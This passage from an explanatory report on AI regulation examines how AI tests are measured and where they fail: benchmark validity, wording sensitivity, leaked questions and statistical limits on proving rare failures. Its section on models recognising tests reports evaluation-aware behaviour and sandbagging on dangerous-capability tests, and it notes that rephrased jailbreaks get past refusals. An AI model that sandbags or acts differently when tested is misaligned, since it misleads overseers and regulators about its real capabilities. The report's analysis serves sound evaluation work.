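The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 300 has 300 wrong answers out of the 600 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it 200 of the facts it used to decline to give, it gets 600 right, still gets 300 wrong and declines 100. It is more useful and no less truthful, but its rate has risen to 300/400, or 75%. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. A regulator could prevent this by also limiting how often a model declines, as China does with its refusal tests.

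The hallucination rate can still be useful in research. It was designed to show how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, which accuracy alone would hide. But a measure used for a legal limit must also stay reliable when companies look for the easiest way to meet that limit.

### One test for everything, or one for each use?

Regulators can compare refrigerators because every manufacturer uses the same test. AI systems do such different jobs that the same test may be pointless for some of them. For example, Piorkowski and colleagues note that fairness between people is irrelevant to a model that predicts manufacturing defects. A model that runs behind a company's firewall may need less protection from attackers than a public one. But if assessors choose different metrics for each system, the results are hard to compare, and Piorkowski and colleagues left this problem open.

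Much recent work favours tailored tests. Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluations of generative AI cannot be "one size fits all", and report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with the system. NIST (2025) likewise described its planned testing standard as a framework to help developers design suitable tests for specific systems. NIST (2026) then sought comments on a separate draft, TEVV-Athlon, which, according to UMBC (2026), helps organisations design assessments around the real-world risks and aims of their systems.

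Letting each company define its own test is probably the right way to learn about a particular product, but it makes a common numerical limit harder to write, because a limit of 5% would not be comparable between companies. Regulators of narrow products have compromised by setting one test for each category. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles even use a different braking figure for shuttles with standing passengers. A general-purpose model, however, could belong to hundreds of categories. Regulators could test each product built on the model, such as a hiring or medical product, by the standards of its own category, but the model's developer would then have no limit of its own to meet.

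To combine the results of many tests into one overall score, somebody has to choose a method, and that choice can decide the outcome. NIST gave the meal planner an overall risk score of 6.30, the highest of its three results, but the average would have been 4.16.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind NIST's scores. Measurements are arranged in a tree, where each branch summarises the ones below it. If an assessor averages the measurements 1, 3, 2 and 2 in pairs and then averages the results, the score is 2. If the assessor uses the maximum at each step, it is 3. If the assessor puts the 1 on one branch and the other three on another, averaging gives 1.67. The tree at least lets a reader see these choices. Greenberg and colleagues think that, until they have better ways to express uncertainty, the method is more suitable for describing a model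 than for comparing it with others.

Weights raise the same problem. AA-Omniscience's overall index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. A model with 450 right answers and 300 wrong ones out of 1,000 scores 15, and a more cautious model with 150 right and 50 wrong scores 10. If wrong answers counted double, the scores would be −15 and 5, and the cautious model would rank higher. The heavier penalty might suit a model used for medical advice, while the lighter one might be enough for a model used in a pub quiz.

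Piorkowski and colleagues accept that people will want overall scores, but warn that a summary can hide critical information and that its caveats tend to get lost, as margins of error do when newspapers report polls. If a regulator relied on an average score, a company could make up for a bad result on discrimination with an excellent one on privacy. Setting a separate limit for each harm would be safer, but it requires agreement on a metric for each one.

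### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

Much of the testing of frontier models measures what a model can do, such as how many hacking tasks it completes. Like a capability threshold, such a score leaves out much of what determines harm. The missing factors include where a model is deployed, what its users intend and how its outputs are filtered, according to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities.

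A model with a given score on a hacking test can cause different amounts of harm, depending on who uses it and how often. Suppose the model raises a criminal group's chance of breaking into a hospital network by three percentage points. If ten groups each make one attempt with it, the expected number of extra break-ins is 0.3. If 1,000 groups do, it is 30. If hospitals first use the model to find and fix their weaknesses, there may be fewer break-ins than before.

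*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses these factors, including how cheaply attackers can adopt a capability and how their resources compare with the defenders'. It still recommends using capability as a stand-in for risk, because thorough threat models are hard to build. It suggests the UK AI Security Institute's cyber levels as an example, which rank tasks by the expertise they require, from a layperson's to a state's. Ranking models by capability is a sensible way to decide which ones need closer attention, but a release limit based on it would treat a model that only hospital security teams can use the same as one that anyone can download.

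Risk also depends on what people could do without the model. In a 2023 exercise, students used chatbots for an hour to look for information relevant to causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia provided substantially similar pointers, so the chatbots' answers did not show how much danger the chatbots had added. Today's models are far more capable, and the result might well be different now, but a test would still need to compare what people can do with and without a model.

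A capability score can also understate risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that several moderate abilities may be enough to act effectively when someone combines them in a suitable workflow, so a model could pass each separate test and still be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues, writing about risk modelling, therefore want assessors to consider the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on who uses a system and for what purpose, which tests of isolated prompts and answers leave out.

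### Can crude metrics improve with use?

Other fields also started with poor metrics. Weidinger and colleagues point out that early thermometers gave different readings, which led their makers to look for a more reliable liquid, and that calibrating the instruments taught scientists more about temperature itself. The car industry first blamed crashes on drivers, but later began to measure a car's "crashworthiness", which in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. On this view, regulators should start with imperfect metrics and revise them after comparing the results with what happens once an AI system is released.

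This is a good reply to the complaint that today's metrics are too crude to use. It works best for harms that people can observe fairly often, such as coding errors. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of generated code that passes its tests but that programmers often misunderstand, which would be a reason to start testing whether code is readable. It works less well for catastrophes, which provide little feedback. Calibration also can't make the fairness metrics in the hiring example agree. For those, the history of crashworthiness may be more helpful than that of thermometers. Crash tests changed to cover pedestrians because people decided that pedestrians counted, not because engineers discovered that a safe car must protect them.

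Developing measurement standards can take decades. According to Guha and colleagues, NIST and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. NIST published standards in 1986 and 1993, and the United States did not collect all ten fingerprints at every visa office and airport until 2008. International standards bodies have worked on AI since 2017, and AI changes much faster than fingerprints do. Regulators who want numerical limits sooner will probably have to choose metrics for particular uses, such as hiring or medical advice, while researchers still disagree about them.

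## Do AI tests measure what they claim, and do their results hold?

A regulator that has chosen a metric still needs a test that measures it. One of the best-known tests for bias in language models is BBQ, a *benchmark* (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models). One of its questions describes Maria and John, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it relies on stereotypes or because it reasons badly, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate bias.

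A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which they cannot observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, for instance well enough to file their taxes, rather than how it scores on a mathematics benchmark. Refrigerator tests hardly raise this question, because the meter records energy use, which is what the buyer cares about.

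One way to check a test is to see whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that were too easy or too sensitive to formatting, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models. BBQ is meant to measure bias, but its accuracy ranking was closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Accuracy is the BBQ score companies usually report, and it is often the only bias result they publish with a new model. If a law limited BBQ errors, a company could comply by improving its model's reasoning without making the model any less biased.

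Safety tests agreed with each other on how models ranked much less than capability tests did. The correlation between the rankings from two tests of bias, or two tests of refusing harmful requests, was often close to zero and sometimes negative. Two tests tended to agree more if they had the same format, such as multiple choice or written answers marked by another AI model, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of a shared subject.

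Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made. Safety may consist of several traits that don't go together, so a model could be careful about weapons but careless about medical advice. In that case, the test designers would not be at fault, but a regulator still couldn't set one limit on "safety".

Part of the trouble may lie in how researchers build benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers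 of the rest could not tell whether a small gap between two models was real. (The review may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.)

A benchmark can also be valid for one claim but not another. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics. They were more doubtful about treating the score as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading and calculation.

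*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and sorts their complaints into nine groups. These are poor records of where the data came from, weak construct validity (doubt that a test measures what it claims to), neglect of the social setting, a narrow focus on English text, commercial pressure, gaming, the habit of adopting a benchmark because others cite it, tests that become too easy as models improve, and risks that nobody thought to test for. In one example, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

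Eriksson and colleagues concluded that benchmarks cannot yet be the only or even the main source of the assurances policymakers want. They work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but were giving their own views. Their conclusion raises a difficulty for the AI Act, because Article 15 relies on the development of benchmarks to define an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

### One model, several scores

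Even a valid test is a poor basis for a legal limit if its result depends on how the tester phrases the questions. Levy and Perl write that small changes in wording make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which Perl wrote with Stanovsky, Keydar and others, but it means something slightly different there.

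Stanovsky and colleagues gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as capital letters or the instruction before the request. Another AI model graded the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B the gap reached 20 points. These gaps are in overall scores, so the share of requests on which a model changed its answer could be larger. The models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, not the leading models of the time.

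An overall score can hide some of the instability. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models, each in five forms. Averaged over the models, the share of unsafe answers was between 8% and 13% in every form. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because no verdict changed when the researchers repeated the standard wording five times with two of the models.

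The results for one of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, show how much depends on the method of counting.

| What the tester counts | Share of requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| Standard English wording | 14.9% |
| Paraphrase | 14.3% |
| Chinese translation | 7.8% |
| English and Chinese mixed | 6.5% |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | 7.3% |
| Average of the five forms | 10.2% |
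| Unsafe in at least one of the five forms | 27.8% |

Under a limit of 10%, this model would pass in three forms and fail in two, and its average would slightly exceed the limit. The 27.8% figure is the most relevant to deliberate misuse, because somebody who gets a refusal can rephrase the request. The average is probably a better guide to what happens when people ask only once.

Scores also depend on tools and other features of the set-up. A model with a calculator will make fewer mistakes on GSM8K, so Bean and colleagues want the benchmark itself to deal with the arithmetic. Tests of *agents* (models that carry out tasks in several steps) often use another AI model to play a customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which changing the simulated customer moved agents' success rates on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points.

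The computing budget can have a larger effect than either. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Two testers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. Companies know that more computation can raise a score. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

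A law could fix the wording, tools and number of attempts by convention, as the refrigerator rule does with its 90 °F room. That would make results comparable but would do less to measure the danger from misuse, because attackers can choose their own wording and budget. A test of that danger would have to allow at least as many attempts as a determined attacker could afford, and that number grows as computing gets cheaper.

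### How tests wear out

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score well by repeating what it has seen. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with programming problems from a competition website. GPT-4 regularly solved the easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. Few developers publish checks for such leaks. In another study of 30 models, developers had reported how far the training data overlapped with the tests for only nine.

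The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. A model succeeds if its changes to the code pass the project's own tests. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had audited a group of problems that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

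OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, or about 82. It had picked problems that models failed, so that percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark, but those 82 alone make up 16% of it. By September 2026 the top score was 97%. If the tests had not changed, the best model failed only 15 problems and must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the flawed tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

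Tests can also overstate what agents can do. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports an audit of 30 leading agents on SWE-bench, in which about one in five "solved" problems had a wrong solution that passed because the tests were weak. Caban describes an airline-booking benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In July, OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026). A repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), came out in October. A legislature that had written SWE-bench Pro into law in February would have needed to amend that law within five months.

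Tests also become too easy. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models score so close together that the differences mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated. The share was 55% among benchmarks more than five years old and already 43% among those less than two years old.

Saturation is less of a problem for a legal limit than for a ranking. The energy rule still works if every new refrigerator meets it. Likewise, a test that nearly all models pass can still screen out a bad one, as long as it measures what it claims to. Saturation matters more in tests for dangerous abilities. Once every new model completes all the hacking tasks in a test, the score no longer shows how far beyond those tasks the latest model could go.

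### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they are in a test, perhaps because the scenario looks artificial, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves badly in a security test, and the testers later replay the scenario with newer models. The newer models misbehave less often, but they also state more often that they are in a test. The lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that they are safer, or just that they are better at recognising tests.

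Volkswagen produced the same effect on purpose. It sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI developer could similarly make a model underperform so that it seems less capable than it is, which is called *sandbagging*. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The models did so and kept their usual scores on harmless tests. Test awareness, though, can distort results without anyone intending it, so a ban on cheating would not prevent the problem.

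### Which problems would defeat a legal limit?

Random error only widens the margin that a limit needs. China's standard, for example, requires at least 90% of 1,000 sampled answers to be free of the listed risks. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass by luck about one time in six. If its developer could draw three samples and submit the best, it would pass about 42% of the time. A regulator can allow for this by permitting one attempt and requiring about 92%, which would leave little doubt that the true rate was above 90%. (Much rarer failures need far larger samples.)

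Testers can also include the effects of wording and marking in the margin if they measure them. Zhou and colleagues want safety scores to carry error bars that cover wording. This need not take many extra tests, since about three of their five forms were enough to find 85% of the requests that produced an unsafe answer in any form. When a score decides whether a company may release a product, Caban proposes that agreement between markers be at least 0.80, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

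Flawed questions can also be fixed once someone finds them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish each question and each model's answer along with the total score. If strong models keep failing a question that weak ones pass, for instance, the official answer may be wrong. The paper's archive holds more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 questions. Published questions can leak into training data, but a regulator could keep its current questions secret and publish them when it retires them.

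Adding a margin doesn't help if a test measures the wrong thing. If BBQ accuracy mostly reflects reasoning, a stricter pass mark selects for better reasoning, and models that pass could still have any amount of bias. Stanovsky and colleagues go further and argue that benchmarks cannot support approval at all. Engineers understand the physics of crashes, so they can infer that a car that survives one at 100 km/h should also survive one at a lower speed, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human oversight for high-risk uses and warnings for the rest.

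This seems right for general-purpose models, but too strong as a general rule. The trial of IDx-DR, the system that detects eye disease, needed no theory of how the software worked, because it tested the software on the kind of patients and photographs it would be used on. Human oversight needs evidence as well, since a reviewer who approves everything adds no safety.

The eye-disease trial shows why a test should be tied to a specific harm in a specific setting. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains why a general score is a weak substitute. Inferring a safe outcome from a model's score means reasoning from the model to the product, from the product to the work after human review, and from that work to its consequences. Good evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For example, some companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations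 because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. For some harms, specific tests don't exist yet. Caban cites an analysis of nearly 195,000 public benchmark questions that found none about self-replication or evading human oversight.

Leaked questions would also defeat a limit, because a company could pass the test without having the quality it was meant to establish. The remedy is an independent tester who writes new questions and keeps them secret. The tester must also be financially independent of the companies. Branford and Kraft (2026) recount in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and that this stayed secret until OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. The tester should also choose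 which version of a model to examine. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has admitted that the company used different models for different benchmarks when it presented Llama 4.

New questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the limit has to change with them. The tester could run both sets on the same models and adjust the limit so that the same models comply under both, as the Department of Energy did for refrigerators in 2021. Doing this every year would be expensive, but a fixed schedule is safer than waiting until a test has visibly failed, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

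Test awareness is the hardest of these problems to fix, because secret questions and independent testers don't prevent it, and a longer test may repeat the same error. Testers can make scenarios more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, though such records exist only after release. Until testers can measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, a regulator could reasonably block a model because of a bad result but not approve one on a good result alone, since recognising a test would normally make a model look safer than it is.

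## Can testing show that an AI system fails rarely enough?

A test can measure the right thing and still be too short to catch a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in a test and none of them is dangerous. Its failure rate might be zero, but a chatbot that fails on average once in 1,000 answers would also give no dangerous answers in about 37% of such tests.

To work out how much a clean run proves, let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run:

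(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This is called the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

A thousand answers without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one failure occurs. A limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials. To test for a rate below one in a million, a program that answers in a tenth of a second could finish the 3 million trials in under four days, if another program could mark the answers. But testing for aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours would take 3 billion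 hours, or about 340,000 years.

### The classic results on software and cars

Aerospace engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

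The two NASA researchers also examined some possible shortcuts. Engineers could correct each error as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one example, the program needed 23 corrections to reach the target, and the last error would take about 340,000 years to appear. Or three teams could each write the program, and the system could use the majority answer. If each version failed once in a million runs and the failures were independent, two of the three would fail together in only about three of every trillion runs. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Language models would probably share mistakes too, since developers train them on much of the same text, so using the majority answer from several models wouldn't prove extreme reliability either.

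Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly by computer. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from 1.1 million years to 16 months. This doesn't help with a flight computer or a car's camera, which process many inputs every second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. They asked what an observer with no other information should expect after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer for the chance that it runs for another t hours is

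t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

An observer may have other information, such as a developer's good record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record justifies. Suppose a development method has produced n products and all of them met their targets. An observer who, again, started with no opinion should then put the chance that the next product meets its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. So when a rule requires a good process, following that process is fairly weak evidence of extreme safety, even if the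 process has never failed.

Some engineers have cited the 1993 arguments to defend aviation's process rules for software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected this reading of their work. They thought good practices were a reasonable way to build software, but complained that nobody had collected much evidence of how well the practices worked. They also noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Such tests still leave doubt about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right.

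*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles a test of self-driving cars would need. It uses the rates at which human drivers cause harm as benchmarks, with 95% confidence throughout.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show that cars are no worse, if the test has no such event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
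| Miles to show that cars are 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 275 million again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. The figures in the last row are larger because they allow for some failures during the test and because a 20% difference is hard to detect. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need to cover 215 billion miles.

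Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure, so a regulator could set a limit on them and check it with a large but feasible test. Deaths are too rare to measure before cars go on sale.

### A proposal to certify AI systems by sampling

Levy and Perl, who want to adapt aviation certification to AI, propose a way to avoid billions of trials. First, a public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which the system must stay reliable. They leave open how the authority should choose the probability, which is a political question. The developer then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system receives a certificate if this bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The tools don't need access to the model's internals, so an independent laboratory could repeat the test.

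Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first tool for neural networks that sort images into categories. It has four steps:

1. Take an image, say of a truck, and make 1,000 copies with small random changes to the pixels.
2. Run the network on every copy and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
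4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a set threshold, such as 0.6.

For one image, the wrong-label scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. A small random disturbance would therefore make the network confidently mislabel this image about 4% of the time.

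The method is attractive because the curve extends beyond the data. If the threshold were six standard deviations above the average, a tester could calculate a failure rate of about one in a billion from only 1,000 copies.

RoMA's result applies to one image. To cover a whole category, *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) applies RoMA to a sample of images and averages the results. It then uses *Hoeffding's inequality* to estimate how far that average is likely to be, at most, from the true average for the category. The paper tested this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using 100 images for each. The network withstood between 99.52% of disturbances (for cats and ships) and 99.91% (for aeroplanes).

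Levy and Perl illustrate the full procedure with an automatic emergency brake that has to recognise pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They multiply the probability of failure under each condition by how often that condition occurs, and the total must stay within the limit. For example, if glare were present for 5% of driving time and the system failed once per 100 million hours of glare, glare would use up half the limit. The case study gives no measured failure rate for a braking system, and Levy and Perl leave trials on a real system to future work.

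The best evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from networks small enough for a computer to calculate the exact failure rate. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with a method that divides all possible inputs into regions and calculates the exact share that cause a failure. On six small networks, the results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network, while the exact method took up to an hour. On five networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so there was no exact result to compare with RoMA's.

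### What the certificate could prove

The six networks failed on between 10% and 95% of disturbed inputs. An error of one percentage point is small for a network that fails half the time, but ten million times as large as a failure limit of one in a billion. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that RoMA can measure very rare failures.

There is good reason to doubt that testing can show this. The highest of 1,000 scores from a normal distribution is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average, but a failure rate of one in a billion depends on the shape of the curve at six standard deviations, where the tester has no data. If the true curve had very slightly thicker tails, such as those of a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, failures would be about 400 times as common as calculated from a normal curve, and 1,000 scores would often be too few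 to reveal the difference.

The scores often don't follow a normal curve. Levy and Katz found that they did for fewer than 13% of 10,000 images. Rescaling helped a great deal, but the tool still gave no result for 10% to 18% of images, depending on the experiment. Levy and Perl suggest that a tester could narrow the range of inputs until the curve fits, and state clearly which inputs the certificate leaves out. However, the excluded inputs could be the dangerous ones.

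Text seems to be harder for the tool than images. When Levy, Ashrov and Katz put typing errors into film reviews, a language model's scores did not follow a normal curve even after rescaling. Even so, the tool's estimate that the model withstood 94.44% of the errors was close to the exact figure of 94.61%. But the tool has been most accurate at failure rates like this one, above 5%, which testers can easily measure without a curve by counting the failures in a sample.

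Hoeffding's inequality creates a different problem. It doesn't assume a normal curve, which makes it dependable but also expensive. For results between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is

n = ln(40) / (2m²) ≈ 1.84 / m²

A margin of 0.01, or one percentage point, takes about 18,400 samples. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2 × 10^18, which would take a computer almost 60,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size for a one-in-a-billion limit in advance, but they don't give the figure. Other formulas need fewer samples for rare events, but without an assumption about the shape of the curve, none needs fewer than the 3 billion required by the rule of three, because a network that always failed on one image in a billion would show no failures in a much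 smaller sample.

The margin in the gRoMA experiment was five percentage points, more than ten times the highest failure rate measured. The tool disturbs only images that the network already labels correctly, so the 6.3% of ordinary test images that this network mislabelled did not lower its score. A similar certificate for an emergency brake would not count cases where the system misses a pedestrian on a clear day, so a regulator would need a separate limit on ordinary mistakes.

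The units in the braking example don't match either, because the tool calculates a probability per disturbed image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour. If a single misread image could cause a failure, a limit of one in a billion per hour would mean a limit of about 3 in 100 trillion per image.

The tool could still support a much looser limit for a narrow product. With about 18,400 representative images, a tester could show that a network with a measured failure rate of 1% has a true rate below 2% under a specified amount of glare, if the curve fits. Levy and Katz also compared categories and found that disturbances were more than four times as likely to cause a confident error with cats as with trucks. They suggest that a system for reading road signs could have a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs. A regulator could use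 such results to compare two products or reject a fragile one.

Levy and Perl's first stage is useful whichever tool a tester chooses, because it requires the authority to set a number before anyone sees the results.

### Attackers, new uses and updates

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Both assumptions are reasonable for an engine on a test bench but often fail for AI.

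An attacker searches for inputs that cause failures. Suppose that one in ten billion small changes to a picture of a stop sign makes a network misread it. Random dirt will almost never produce that change, but an attacker may find it and can then use it every time. RoMA therefore limits its claims to random faults, such as a scratched lens. Similarly, someone who discovers a wording that gets past a chatbot's refusals can publish it, and thousands of people can then cause the same failure. If a chatbot answers 3,000 ordinary questions without failing, that is almost no evidence that it would withstand such an attack.

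The questions in a test may not be independent either. If a tester writes 3,000 questions by filling in 100 templates, and the model responds the same way to every version of a template, the test amounts to 100 trials. A test with no failures would then show a failure rate below 3% rather than below 0.1%.

Changes in how people use a system can raise its failure rate even if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that testers could not apply a result from one environment to another. For example, a chatbot might give a harmful answer to 1 in 100 medical questions and 1 in 10,000 others. If medical questions made up 1% of its use, about 2 in 10,000 answers would be harmful. If they grew to 10%, about 11 in 10,000 would be, and a certificate based on the earlier mix would be out of date.

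Developers often change their models. Littlewood and Strigini warned that trying to correct one error can introduce another, with no limit on how much worse the new one may be. Strictly speaking, each update restarts the count of trials without a failure. If a developer updated a system every month and wanted to show each time that it failed less than once in a million hours, it would have to run about 4,100 copies continuously. The company responsible for a product may not control the updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many products run on another company's language model, which that company can change without notice.

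Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. Retesting this often is practical for failure limits of about 1%, since the test is automatic and fairly quick. They would also have the system detect conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and switch to a safe fallback. This suits a car, which can slow down and stop, but is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has defined the normal range of requests.

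### Evidence from real use

Once a product is on the market, its users provide far more trials than any tester could run. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about five months. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day would complete 3 billion trials in three days. Lee and colleagues therefore propose linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements of the system, so that the case changes as new data arrive.

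However, monitoring counts only the failures that somebody notices. The police usually hear about a fatal crash, but a person who follows bad medical advice may never find out it was bad. The public also bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies before widespread use, and rules that regulators revise as results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand a pilot. If a system has had no failures and the next stage will add a tenth as much use as it has had so far, the chance of at least one failure in that stage is about 9%. If the next stage will add ten times as much use, the chance is about 91%. These figures assume that nobody knows anything else about the system, which is pessimistic, but they suggest that a pilot with 1,000 users and no failures is weak support for a release to millions.

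In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that regulators could set a looser limit for the start of a system's working life. They would then openly accept a certain risk and would not have to pretend that the tests had proved more than they could. This seems better than an official limit of one in a billion that nobody can check.

Comparison with human performance can also justify a looser limit. Littlewood and Strigini noted that human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the total harm. Delay can also cause harm. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing self-driving cars sooner, and letting them improve on the road, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time.

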